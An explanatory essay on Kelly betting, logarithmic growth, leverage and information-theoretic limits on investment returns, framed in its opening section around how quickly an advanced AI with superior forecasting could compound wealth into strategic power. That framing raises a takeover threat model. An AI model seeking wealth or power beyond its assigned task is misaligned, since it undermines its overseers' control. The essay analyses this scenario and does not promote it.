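# Kelly Betting and How Fast a Forecasting Edge Can Compound

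## Bets, edges and compounding: the background

The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing how much money to stake on a favourable bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible over a long run of bets, with winnings reinvested. The same mathematics bears on how quickly an advanced AI that forecast events or prices better than everyone else could become rich enough through betting to matter strategically. Some writers on AI risk think that superior prediction would soon lead to power. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, includes the quick generation of "vast wealth" in his summary of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system doing. Others expect compounding to be slower and riskier than it looks, partly because there are limits to how far ahead anyone can forecast. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes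 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty accumulates the further ahead one predicts, until extra computing power no longer helps.

### The terms

Most of the examples in the table below come from *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006), a chapter by the American mathematician and fund manager Edward Thorp, and *The Kelly Criterion*, a short tutorial by the computer scientist Ben Lynn.

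| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bankroll | All the money a bettor can stake and reinvest | Someone with $100 for betting and $900 put away for rent has a bankroll of $100 |
| Odds | The profit a winning bet pays per unit staked | At 5 to 1, a winning $1 bet earns $5 and the bettor gets the $1 back |
| Edge | The expected profit per unit staked | An even-money bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 cents per dollar |
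| Variance | The average squared distance of a result from its mean; its square root is the standard deviation | A $1 bet on the same coin: variance 0.96, standard deviation 0.98 |
| Sharpe ratio (S) | Expected return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of the return | Shares with an expected return of 11% a year and a standard deviation of 15%, when Treasury bills pay 6%: 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33 |
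| Leverage | Positions larger than one's own capital, held with borrowed money or derivatives | $100 of shares bought with $50 of one's own and a $50 loan: leverage of 2 |
| Growth rate (g) | The expected change in the natural logarithm of wealth, per bet or per year | Staking 6% of the bankroll each time on an even-money coin that lands heads 53% of the time: 0.0018 per bet |
| Doubling time | 0.693 divided by g | For the 53% coin: 0.693 / 0.0018 = 385 bets |

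A bettor has an edge, and so profits on average, only when an outcome is likelier than the odds imply. A bet at even money breaks even if its chance of winning is 50%, and a bet at 5 to 1 breaks even if its chance is one in six. John Kelly, the Bell Labs researcher who gave the rule its name, calls odds "fair" when they match the true probabilities exactly. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) counts odds as the dollars returned per dollar staked, including the stake, so 5 to 1 appears as 6 in his formulas. He also observes that in pooled betting, where the losers' money pays the winners, odds drift towards fairness because people bet on outcomes with generous odds, and the extra bets reduce the payout. He thought the same feedback probably operates in stock-market speculation.

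How fast money can grow depends on how widely a bet's outcomes vary as well as on its edge. Lynn compares the 60% coin with a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time, with a bet on six paying 5 to 1. The die's edge is 5 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.2, the same as the coin's. But most bets on the die lose and a few win a lot, so the standard deviation of a $1 bet is 2.4, compared with 0.98 for the coin. Lynn finds that with the best possible stakes, the coin yields about 2% growth per bet and the die about 0.4%. The doubling times are 34 bets for the coin and 182 for the die.

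Leverage enlarges both gains and losses, and it changes with prices even if the investor doesn't trade. In October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 23% in one day. An investor who held $100 of the index, bought with $50 of their own money and $50 of borrowed money, would have ended the day with $77 of shares and the same $50 debt. They would have had $27 of their original $50 left, a loss of 46%. As Thorp points out, their leverage would also have risen from 2 to 2.85, so another fall of the same size would cause a larger percentage loss unless they sold some shares during the crash.

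Units often cause confusion in this field. A fund that gains 20% a year has a growth rate of 0.182, the natural logarithm of 1.2, and doubles in 3.8 years. Kelly used logarithms to base two, which give the doubling rate, or the number of doublings per period. The same fund has a doubling rate of 0.26 per year. Sharpe ratios also depend on the period used. If the returns of different days are independent, the yearly ratio is the daily one times the square root of the number of trading days, so 0.1 per day corresponds to about 1.6 per year.

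### Why the average return misleads

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) gives the example of a player who starts with $1 and bets it on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. After one toss, the player has either $1.50 or $0.60. The mean is $1.05, a gain of 5%. If the player bets everything again, there are four equally likely results: $2.25 after two heads, $0.90 after one head and one tail (in either order), and $0.36 after two tails. The mean rises to about $1.10, but three of the four results are losses, and the typical player, with one head and one tail, loses 10%.

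The gap widens with every toss. After 100 tosses the mean is about $131, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has half a cent. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. More than half of the $131 comes from sequences with 71 or more heads, which occur about once in 62,000 tries. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) likewise explains that nearly all players end with negligible wealth and a few exponentially growing fortunes keep the mean rising. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that the expected value grows 5% a round while the individual's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run.

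The coin game is "non-ergodic", meaning that the average over many players at one moment differs from the average over one player's whole history. This matters for AI agents as well as people, because AI agents are commonly trained to maximise expected reward. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) simulates ten agents that start with 100 units each and play the coin game for 1,000 tosses. By then, any given agent has roughly a one in 7,000 chance of being ahead. An agent that learned to maximise the expected value at each step would still keep playing, and according to the paper, such training can produce policies with a negative long-term growth rate.

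Logarithms give the right average because they turn the product into a sum. A player's wealth after many tosses is the starting sum times one factor per toss, 1.5 or 0.6. Percentages do not add up across such factors: +50% and −40% look like a total of +10%, and the actual result is −10%. The natural logarithm of a number is the power of e (about 2.718) that equals it, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

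ln(1.5 × 0.6) = ln 1.5 + ln 0.6 = 0.405 − 0.511 = −0.105 = ln 0.9 (to rounding)

On this scale the loss is larger than the win. The growth rate g is the average per toss, which is half of −0.105, or −0.053, so wealth shrinks by a factor of about 0.949 per toss. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent results settles down to its expected value. The law applies to the logarithm of wealth, which is a sum, but not in the same way to wealth itself, where one extreme sequence can outweigh all the others.

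In Thorp's model of continuously changing prices, the growth rate of an investment held without leverage is its mean return minus half its variance. The same formula approximates the coin's growth rate. The coin's return has a standard deviation of 45%, and therefore a variance of 0.2025, so the formula gives 0.05 − 0.101 = −0.051, close to the exact −0.053. For the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, Thorp's rough figures of 11% for the mean and 15% for the standard deviation give 0.11 − 0.011 = 0.099. The growth rate is below the mean return by about one percentage point a year for the index and by about twice the edge for the coin.

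All this applies only when the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. Kelly says this man should take the bet with the highest expected value, because his gains add up rather than multiply. If he put a fresh dollar on the 50/40 coin 10,000 times, he could expect to gain about $500, with a standard deviation of only $45. The average return is a sound guide for him, but relying on it would ruin a player who keeps staking all his money.

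It would be a mistake to conclude that the coin is a bad bet. The example usually comes with the assumption, often left in the fine print, that the player stakes everything on every toss, and Lynn objects that this assumption does all the damage. He is right. A player who stakes a quarter of the bankroll each time, and keeps the rest in cash, multiplies it by 1.125 on a win and by 0.9 on a loss. A win and a loss together now leave 1.0125 times the starting sum, a small gain, and after 1,000 tosses the typical player has about 500 times the original money. The coin and its 5% edge are the same as before. Only the stake has changed. (Why a quarter, and not a third or a tenth, is the problem that Kelly's derivation solves.)

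The same bet can therefore suit one bankroll and harm another. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954) illustrates the effect of bankroll size with a fair, even-money bet of 50 ducats. A player who owns 100 ducats ends with 50 or 150. The geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) is less than 87, so by Bernoulli's measure the bet is equivalent to losing more than 13 ducats. For a player who owns 200, the same bet is equivalent to losing just over six.

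Bernoulli also applied the rule to insurance. A Petersburg merchant is expecting a cargo worth 10,000 rubles by sea. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route, so the average loss is 500 rubles, and an insurer charges 800 to cover it. By the geometric mean, the merchant should buy the cover if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and the insurer should sell it if he has more than about 14,243 rubles. The deal then raises the geometric mean of each man's wealth, though it lowers the merchant's expected wealth by 300 rubles.

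### From Bernoulli to Thorp

Bernoulli arrived at the logarithm through a puzzle about what a gamble is worth to the person playing it. His cousin Nicolas had proposed a game that pays one ducat if a coin first lands heads on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, yet any sensible person would sell the right to play for twenty ducats. Bernoulli answered that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, which makes the utility of wealth logarithmic. Kelly reached the same function in 1956 without any assumption about utility. His paper is about how fast a gambler's capital can grow if a private but sometimes faulty wire tells him the likely results of baseball games while he can still bet at the old odds. Kelly insists that the logarithm appears only because it is "additive in repeated bets".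 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed the paper to Thorp at MIT in 1960, shortly after Thorp had worked out how to gain an edge at blackjack by counting cards. Thorp used Kelly's rule to set his stakes, which for a simple even-money bet means betting a share of the bankroll equal to the edge. He used the method in casinos and published it in *Beat the Dealer* in 1962. In November 1969 he began to run an investment partnership on the same principle, buying and selling related securities against each other. By his account, it and its successors had returned about 20% a year by May 1998, with a standard deviation of about 6%. Thorp argues that luck does not explain the result, because it came from about 1.25 million trades with a total value of about $80 billion. This is fair evidence of an edge but weaker evidence for the value of the Kelly rule, since the record does not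 separate what he earned by finding good bets from what he earned by sizing them well.

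## The bet size that makes wealth grow fastest

A bettor maximises expected wealth by staking everything on each favourable bet, because every extra dollar staked raises the expected total. *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, by the UCLA statistician Thomas Ferguson, gives the example of a player who can bet at even money once a day for 20 days, with a two-in-three chance of winning each time. Staking everything multiplies expected wealth by 4/3 a day, or by about 315 over the 20 days. But a single loss wipes the player out. The player has about a 0.03% chance of winning all 20 bets and ending with about a million times the starting sum, and a 99.97% chance of ending with nothing. The longer the game lasts, the closer the chance of ruin comes to 100%.

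Thorp notes that making the smallest allowed bet minimizes the chance of ruin but also minimizes the expected gain. The stake that makes wealth grow fastest lies between that minimum and betting everything.

### Deriving the Kelly fraction

Suppose a bettor stakes the same share f of the bankroll on every bet, at even money. Each bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The order of wins and losses makes no difference, so after n bets, with W wins and L losses:

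wealth = start × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the average growth per bet:

ln(wealth / start) / n = (W/n) ln(1 + f) + (L/n) ln(1 − f)

By the law of large numbers, the share of wins W/n settles down to p and the share of losses to q. The growth rate is therefore

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

To find the highest point of this curve, take its slope:

p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f) = (p − q − f) / ((1 + f)(1 − f))

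The slope is positive while f is below p − q and negative above it, so the curve has one peak, at

f* = p − q = 2p − 1

For an even-money bet, the fraction of the bankroll that makes wealth grow fastest equals the edge. In Ferguson's game that fraction is one third, and the growth rate is 0.0566 a day. The median player, with 13 wins and 7 losses, ends the 20 days with about 2.5 times the starting sum, and the chance of finishing ahead is 81%. Expected wealth is about 8 times the starting sum, compared with 315 times for betting everything each day.

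If a winning bet pays b units per unit staked, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf, and the same steps give

f* = (bp − q) / b = p − q/b

The numerator of the first fraction is the edge, so the Kelly fraction is the edge divided by the odds. The 60% coin and the loaded die of the previous section both have an edge of 0.2, but the Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll for the coin and only 4% for the die, which pays 5 to 1. Tepelyan and Lam (2026) point out in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* that the Kelly fraction is always below the probability of winning, so a bet with a 5% chance of winning never justifies a stake of more than 5% of the bankroll, whatever the odds.

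Some bets lose only part of the stake, and a short seller can lose more than the stake. Thorp covers both cases by letting a bet lose *a* units per unit staked, which makes the best stake (*bp* − *aq*)/(*ab*) of the bankroll. For the fair coin that gains 50% or loses 40%, the edge is 0.05 and 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25, so wealth grows fastest when the bettor stakes a quarter of the bankroll.

The chance of winning, p, may also change from one bet to the next. Ferguson proves that a bettor who wants the highest expected logarithm of final wealth should still stake 2p − 1 of the bankroll at the current p, rather than pass up a small edge today to save money for a better one tomorrow. The logarithm of final wealth is a sum, and today's stake affects only today's term. The result holds even if the bettor learns about the odds along the way. In one of his examples, a player bets on the colour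 of each card before it appears from a shuffled deck with equal numbers of red and black cards. With 52 cards, the player stakes nothing on the first. If it is black, 26 of the remaining 51 cards are red, so the player stakes 1/51 of the bankroll on red. A player who follows the rule to the end multiplies the bankroll by about 9.1 (2^52 divided by the number of possible colour orders), whatever order the cards come in.

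A bettor who makes several bets at once should stake slightly less on each. For two independent 53% coins tossed together, Thorp's formula gives 5.98% on each, compared with 6% for one coin alone. If the two coins always landed the same way, they would amount to a single bet, and the right stake would be 3% on each. No simple formula covers the general case. As Tepelyan and Lam explain, N simultaneous bets have 2^N joint outcomes, so direct calculation becomes impractical beyond about 24 bets. Their method handles hundreds, provided the bets are independent.

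### The growth curve of a 53% coin

Thorp's main example is the even-money 53% coin. Its Kelly fraction is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06, and the growth rate at that stake is

g = 0.53 ln(1.06) + 0.47 ln(0.94) = 0.0309 − 0.0291 = 0.0018 per bet

At this rate the bankroll doubles in about 385 bets. The table applies the same formula to other stakes. The third column shows the wealth of a player who wins exactly 530 of 1,000 bets, and the last column shows the mean wealth of all players. Both are multiples of the starting sum.

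| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Wealth after 530 wins in 1,000 bets | Mean wealth after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00055 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 0.00135 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 6% | 0.00180 | 6.1 | 36 |
| 9% | 0.00135 | 3.9 | 218 |
| 12% | −0.00002 | 0.98 | 1,300 |
| 15% | −0.0023 | 0.10 | 7,800 |
| 20% | −0.0082 | 0.0003 | 152,000 |

Mean wealth keeps rising with the stake, but the typical player's wealth peaks at a stake of 6% and falls at higher stakes. Growth falls to zero at a stake of 11.97%, almost exactly twice the Kelly fraction, because for small stakes g is close to 0.06f − f²/2, which is zero at f = 0.12. A player who stakes 9% grows no faster than one who stakes 3%, and has far larger swings in wealth.

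If a player bets more than the zero point, the bankroll shrinks towards nothing, even though every bet is favourable. A player who always stakes a fixed share never quite reaches zero, so Thorp defines ruin as wealth eventually falling below any positive sum, however small. If the player bets exactly at the zero point, wealth swings ever more widely and eventually passes every upper and lower limit. Thorp uses this result to correct a writer who thought that wealth would drift back to the starting sum.

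### What the rule guarantees in the long run

Kelly compared his rule only with others that stake a fixed share of the bettor's money. He left open whether another kind of rule, such as one that raises the stake after a loss, could do better. In 1961 the probabilist Leo Breiman proved in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* that no rule based on past results can beat Kelly's in the long run. The proof assumes independent repeats of one game, with finitely many outcomes, known probabilities and money that the bettor can divide as finely as necessary.

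Breiman's test adds up, bet by bet, how far the rival's expected logarithmic growth falls short of the maximum. If the total grows without limit, the rival's fortune shrinks to nothing as a share of the Kelly bettor's. A rival who always stakes some other fixed share falls short by the same amount every time, so the total grows without limit. A rival who departs from the rule for the first hundred bets and then adopts it may stay ahead for good if those early bets went well. This is why the theorem is stated only for rivals with an "essentially different" strategy.

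For the even-money coin, the reason takes one line of algebra. At the Kelly fraction a win multiplies wealth by 2p and a loss by 2q. If a rival stakes f on the same toss, the expected ratio of the rival's multiplier to the Kelly bettor's is

p × (1 + f)/(2p) + q × (1 − f)/(2q) = (1 + f)/2 + (1 − f)/2 = 1

The rival's wealth, measured as a multiple of the Kelly bettor's, has an expected value of 1 after every toss, whatever the rival stakes. Because this multiple is never negative and its expected value stays at 1, it has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10. In the general case, the expected value can fall but can't rise. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) uses this to show that the chance of a rival ever being more than λ times as rich as the Kelly bettor is at most 1/λ. A rival who stakes everything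 on the 53% coin reaches this limit exactly, with a 53% chance of being 1/0.53 = 1.89 times as rich as the Kelly bettor after one toss.

Algoet and Cover also drop the assumption of independent, identical bets. In their model, returns may follow any pattern and may depend on the past. The investor can't borrow, and in each period picks the portfolio with the highest expected logarithmic return, given everything that has happened so far. No other strategy can then keep pulling ahead by a factor that grows exponentially. If the market is also "stationary and ergodic" (its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and one long history is enough to reveal it), the growth rate of the investor's wealth settles to a constant, and no other strategy has a higher one. The theorem requires the investor to know the true probabilities of the next period's returns, which is a demanding condition,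 and it guarantees nothing about portfolios chosen without that knowledge.

Breiman also proved that the Kelly bettor's expected number of bets to reach a target sum exceeds the minimum possible by at most a constant, which is the same for every target. As the target grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time, though this result excludes games where every change in the logarithm of wealth is a whole multiple of one number. Thorp approximates the expected number of bets by ln(target / start) / g. Multiplying a bankroll by 1,000 on the 53% coin takes about 3,800 bets at the 6% stake and about 5,100 at 3%.

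The Kelly rule isn't always the fastest way to reach a nearby target. Money beyond the target doesn't help a bettor who only wants to reach it, so a bettor who is close should stake just enough to get there with a win. Breiman conjectured that the best plan was to bet the Kelly fraction up to some threshold and then switch to this smaller stake. Hayes (2011), in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*, disproved this with a coin that lands heads two times in three and pays 2 to 1. The Kelly fraction is one half, so a win doubles the bankroll and a loss halves it. A bettor who starts with a half, a quarter or an eighth of the target can do no better than the Kelly fraction, which takes three bets per doubling on average. But from 7/18 of the target, any plan of Breiman's type takes 14/3 bets on average, and Hayes found a different plan that takes 13/3. Its first stake is below the Kelly fraction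 and brings the bettor to exactly two thirds of the target after a win or one quarter after a loss. The saving of a third of a bet is negligible for anyone who wants to multiply a small sum many times over.

A larger reservation is that the Kelly fraction's advantage can take a very long time to show. Thorp compares betting the Kelly fraction, 2% for a coin that wins 51% of the time, with betting 1% or 3% on the same tosses. After 10,000 bets the Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of either one, and it takes 160,000 bets to raise that to 98%. Thorp replies that differences in edge take just as long to show. A player with a 1.1% edge needs two million bets to have an 84% chance of winning more than a player with a 1.0% edge, yet nobody would call the larger edge unimportant. This is a good reason to prefer the Kelly fraction to nearby stakes, but a bettor with a small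 edge and a few hundred bets can't count on the theorem to put them ahead.

### Continuous trading

A trader can adjust a position at any time, and can use leverage. Let m be an asset's expected yearly return, s its standard deviation and r the risk-free interest rate. A trader with leverage f holds f times their own capital in the asset, and lends or borrows the difference at r. Their expected return is r + f(m − r) and its variance is f²s². Over a short period the return x is small, and ln(1 + x) is then close to x − x²/2. Averaging the first term gives the expected return, and averaging the second gives half the variance:

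g(f) = r + f(m − r) − f²s²/2

Thorp shows that the leftover terms vanish as the periods become shorter. The excess return m − r grows in proportion to leverage, while the cost of variance grows with its square. The slope of the curve is (m − r) − fs², which is zero at

f* = (m − r)/s²

The best leverage is the excess return divided by the variance. Putting it back into the growth formula gives

g(f*) = r + (m − r)²/s² − (m − r)²/(2s²) = r + S²/2

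where S = (m − r)/s is the yearly Sharpe ratio. At this leverage, the variance takes away exactly half of the extra expected return. Two assets with the same Sharpe ratio allow the same maximum growth, even if one is much more volatile, because the trader can make up the difference with leverage. Doubling the Sharpe ratio makes growth above the risk-free rate four times as fast. With no interest on cash, a ratio of 1 gives a growth rate of 0.5 a year and a doubling time of 1.4 years, and a ratio of 2 gives a doubling time of about four months.

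Thorp's rough figures for the S&P 500 (m = 0.11, s = 0.15, r = 0.06) give a best leverage of 2.22 and a growth rate of 0.116 a year, compared with 0.099 without leverage. The investor more than doubles the risk to cut the doubling time from 7 years to 6. This gain depends on borrowing at the risk-free rate. If the loan costs 8%, the best leverage falls to 1.33 and the growth rate to 0.100, almost the same as without leverage.

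Taxes can raise the best leverage. If the state taxes gains and refunds losses at the same rate, Thorp notes, the tax shrinks both by the same proportion. The investor can offset this by holding a larger position, and then loses only the tax on the risk-free return. At a 45% tax rate, the best leverage for the index rises from 2.22 to about 4. Thorp warns that margin rules typically forbid positions that large, and that such positions are dangerous for anyone who can't adjust them continuously.

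The formula for traders and the one for coins agree when the edge is small. Tepelyan and Lam show that the Kelly fraction of a win-or-lose bet approaches the edge divided by the variance as the edge shrinks. For the 53% coin, S is 0.06 per bet and S²/2 is 0.0018, which matches the exact growth rate to four decimal places. When the edge is large, S²/2 is too high. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, S is 0.75 per bet and S²/2 is 0.28, but the exact maximum growth rate is 0.19. The wealth of a very good forecaster who bets on single events would therefore grow more slowly than S²/2.

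The result on time carries over to trading. Kardaras and Platen (2009), in *Minimizing the expected market time to reach a certain wealth level*, measure wealth relative to a savings account and allow prices to jump. If the statistical behaviour of returns stays constant, the expected time to multiply wealth by a given factor is at least the logarithm of that factor divided by the maximum growth rate, whatever the strategy. The Kelly portfolio comes close to this minimum, and reaches it exactly if prices never jump. If the portfolio's largest upward jump is 10%, its expected time exceeds the minimum by at most a seventh of a doubling time. But when market conditions change at random, the Kelly portfolio may no longer minimise expected calendar time. It then minimises the expected value of what the paper calls market time, which runs faster when the opportunities for growth are better.

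### Conditions for the result

Kelly considered it essential that the gambler can reinvest profits and vary the amount staked. Withdrawals slow growth. A fund that pays out 5% of its capital every year lowers its growth rate by about 0.05, almost half of the 0.116 in Thorp's leveraged index example.

Stakes must also be divisible. With a $1 minimum bet, someone betting on the 53% coin can't stake as little as 6% of a bankroll below about $17, and must either overbet or stop. Thorp considers this a minor problem because the chance of ruin is negligible if the minimum is small relative to the starting bankroll.

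Wrong probabilities do more damage. Someone who believes the 53% coin lands heads 56% of the time will stake 12%, and at that stake the growth rate is zero.

Finally, the bet must not change the odds. Thorp's coin-tosser plays against an "infinitely wealthy opponent", and Breiman's gambler has an infinitely wealthy friend who matches any stake, but real betting pools are finite. Suppose a pool holds $100,000, of which $20,000 is on a horse with a 25% chance of winning, and the track takes no cut. The horse pays 4 to 1, so the Kelly stake is 6.25% of the bettor's wealth. A bettor with $1,000 would stake $62.50, which barely moves the odds. A bettor with $1 million would stake $62,500, which would cut the payout on a win from $5 to $1.97 per dollar staked. The bettor needs $4 to break even, and the payout falls to that level at a stake of about $6,667. According to *KellyBench* (2026), a paper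 about testing AI models on long series of betting decisions, the professional gambler Bill Benter limited his Kelly stakes because large bets move the odds, and cut them further because his probability estimates could be wrong.

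## How information and risk limit the growth rate

The Kelly formulas convert a known edge into a growth rate, but they don't determine how large an edge a forecaster can have. In his paper, Kelly measured the bettor's advantage in bits, which gives a limit on growth that applies to any forecaster.

### Kelly's private wire

The baseball teams in Kelly's example are equally matched, so the gambler with the private wire can bet at even money. If the wire is always accurate, he bets everything on each game and doubles his money every time. Kelly notes that with one game a week, the wire is worth as much as an investment that pays 100% interest a week.

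Each message settles a question with two equally likely answers, so it carries one bit of information, and one bit per bet gives one doubling per bet. Kelly showed that the same exchange rate holds for a wire that is sometimes wrong. If it is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the gambler's highest possible doubling rate is

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

The 1 is the gambler's uncertainty before the message, in bits. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards, called entropy. The difference is the mutual information between the message and the result.

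A wire that is right 53% of the time turns an even-money bet into the 53% coin:

G = 1 − 0.4854 − 0.5120 = 0.0026

The wire carries 0.0026 bits per game, so the gambler needs 1/0.0026 = 385 games to double his money. Thorp's growth formula gives the same doubling time for this coin.

Kelly also covered races with many horses. If the track takes no cut, the gambler should spread his whole bankroll over the field in proportion to the chance he gives each horse after hearing the wire, and he can ignore the posted odds. Bets on opposite outcomes cancel, so at even money, someone who puts 53% of the bankroll on heads and 47% on tails has in effect staked 6% on heads, which is the Kelly fraction.

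If the posted odds are wrong, the gambler's money grows even without a wire. The growth rate is then the relative entropy of the true probabilities P from the probabilities Q in the odds:

D(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P × log(P/Q)

This is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. A wire adds its own information on top. Hirono and Hidaka (2018), in *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling*, derive the sum for an even-money game with an informant who is sometimes wrong. Suppose the player wins 60% of the time and the informant is right 70% of the time. Without the informant, growth is 0.020 per bet and money doubles in 34 bets. The tips carry 0.114 bits each, or 0.079 in natural logarithms, which raises growth to 0.099 and cuts the doubling time to 7 bets. (The player must be free to bet on a loss when the tip is bad.)

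When the bookmaker takes a cut, a bit of information no longer yields one doubling of the bettor's money. Suppose a bookmaker pays a profit of $10 on a winning $11 bet. A bettor who is right 53% of the time has the same information as before, but the Kelly stake falls from 6% to 1.3% of the bankroll, and the doubling time rises from 385 bets to about 9,000. A bettor who is right 52% of the time has no profitable bet at these odds.

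Kelly found that a house cut can also make it worthwhile to place some bets that lose money on average. For example, horse A might have a 60% chance of winning and pay even money, horse B a 30% chance and pay 2.2 to 1, and horse C a 10% chance and pay 3 to 1. A bet on B loses 4 cents per dollar on average. Under Kelly's formulas, the bettor still stakes 13% of the bankroll on B, alongside 33% on A, because B pays out in some of the races that A loses. Growth is 0.034 per race with both bets, compared with 0.020 for the best stake on A alone.

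### The Barron–Cover bound

A bet on a losing horse loses the whole stake, but shares rise and fall by varying amounts and rarely become worthless. In 1988, Barron and Cover proved in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* that Kelly's equality becomes an upper limit for stocks. Their investor divides the bankroll among several stocks in each period, without borrowing or short selling, and picks the portfolio with the highest expected logarithm of wealth. A signal raises the investor's doubling rate by at most the mutual information between the signal and the returns, so one bit of mutual information per period adds at most one doubling per period.

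The proof starts with an investor who has no signal and believes a wrong model. Returns follow a distribution F, but the investor believes G, and f and g are the two probability densities. Let S_F be the factor by which the right portfolio multiplies wealth, and S_G the factor for the investor's own portfolio. The cost of the mistake is the average of log(S_F/S_G) under F, the true distribution. Barron and Cover split it in two:

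log(S_F/S_G) = log(S_F/S_G × g/f) + log(f/g)

The average of the last term is the relative entropy D(F‖G). The average of the other term is at most zero. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the factor g/f converts an average under F into an average under G, so the other term averages at most the logarithm of the expected wealth ratio under G. If G were true, the investor's portfolio would be the Kelly portfolio, and the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly investor's is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. A wrong model therefore lowers the doubling rate by at most D(F‖G).

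The result for signals follows from this. Let F be the distribution of returns given the signal, and G the distribution without it. An investor who ignores the signal invests as if G were true, which lowers the growth rate by at most D(F‖G). The average of this bound over all possible signals is the mutual information between the signal and the returns.

An investor may gain much less than the limit. Barron and Cover describe a market with two assets. The first always returns exactly the money invested. The second falls to either half or three quarters of its price, with equal chances, and a signal reveals in advance which it will be. The signal carries a full bit and is worth nothing, because the investor should avoid the second asset in both cases. (A short seller would profit from the fall, but with or without the signal.)

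Weinberger (2009), in *Pragmatic Information Rates, Generalizations of the Kelly Criterion, and Financial Market Efficiency*, calls the information someone uses in a decision "pragmatic information", and defines a market as efficient if its past contains no pragmatic information relevant to current prices. By this definition, a market can be inefficient even if nobody can predict whether prices will rise or fall. Weinberger's example is a standard model in which calm and turbulent periods tend to persist. Suppose shares earn 5% a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 10% in half of all years and 20% in the other half. A trader who can't tell which kind of year it is does best with leverage of 2, which adds 0.050 a year to growth. A trader who can tell uses leverage of 5 in calm years and 1.25 in turbulent ones, which adds 0.078. This advantage disappears if expected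 returns rise in proportion to the variance.

For bets at odds without a house cut, the cost of a wrong model is exactly its relative entropy from the truth, which gives a simple formula:

growth rate = D(truth‖odds) − D(truth‖bettor's beliefs)

*KellyBench* explains that a bettor's money grows only if their model is closer to the truth than the market's. A bettor who thinks a 53% coin is a 56% coin gains nothing at even-money odds, because the belief and the odds are about equally far from the truth, 0.0018 in each case. A very accurate forecaster also gains nothing in a market that is just as accurate.

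*Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (Sharma, 2026) shows that the loss of growth from using a mistaken model is also exact for a trader who can adjust positions continuously and borrow freely. Sharma adds that the trader, relying on the mistaken model, expects to beat the true Kelly portfolio. If the real and imagined edges stay constant, this expected lead grows exactly as fast as the actual shortfall.

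Market information usually arrives over time, and part of it is in past prices that everyone can see. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2009) extends the bound to this case. Its measure, directed information, counts only what the signals received so far reveal about the next outcome beyond what past outcomes reveal. In the paper's example, two horses race repeatedly, the last winner tends to win again, and a gambler gets an unreliable tip before each race. If the last winner repeats 60% of the time and the tip is right 70% of the time, betting on past results alone gives 0.029 doublings of wealth per race, and the tips add 0.114. Tips about later races would add more, because tomorrow's likely winner is evidence about today's winner.

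Leverage doesn't remove the limit. *The Shannon information of filtrations and the additional logarithmic utility of insiders* (Ankirchner, Dereich and Imkeller, 2006) models an insider who trades continuously and may borrow any amount, provided their wealth stays positive. If the insider learns something at the start, and the price is the only source of randomness in the market, the expected gain in the logarithm of wealth equals the information learned. In one example, the insider knows whether a share will rise above a certain level during the trading period. A yes-or-no fact carries at most one bit, so on average it is worth at most one extra doubling of wealth, however the insider trades. If the chance of a yes was 10%, the fact is worth less than half a doubling.

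More precise knowledge increases the insider's gain. Suppose the insider learns the logarithm of the final price with an error one tenth as large as its standard deviation. Ankirchner and colleagues' formula for this case gives a gain of 2.3, which multiplies the insider's typical wealth by 10. Each further halving of the error roughly doubles that wealth again. A forecaster's growth over a year therefore depends on how many new bits of information about prices they can obtain that year.

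### When the investor gets only part of the signal

In *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (1998), Erkip and Cover consider an adviser who sees a signal but can pass on only R bits about it per bet. The investor's doubling rate rises by at most R, and each further bit adds less than the one before.

In a horse race, the first bits describing a signal each add a number of doublings of the bettor's wealth equal to the square of the maximal correlation between the signal and the result. The maximal correlation is the highest correlation obtainable by assigning numbers to the possible values of each. If two horses are equally likely to win and a signal is right 80% of the time, its correlation with the result is 0.6, so a very short description of many signals together adds 0.36 doublings per bit. Passing on the whole signal takes one bit per race and adds 0.28 doublings.

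The decline is steeper when the signal and the outcome are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The first bit per bet adds 0.67 doublings, the second 0.35 and the third 0.12. Even a perfect description of the signal can't bring the total above 1.2 doublings, because the signal doesn't fully determine the outcome.

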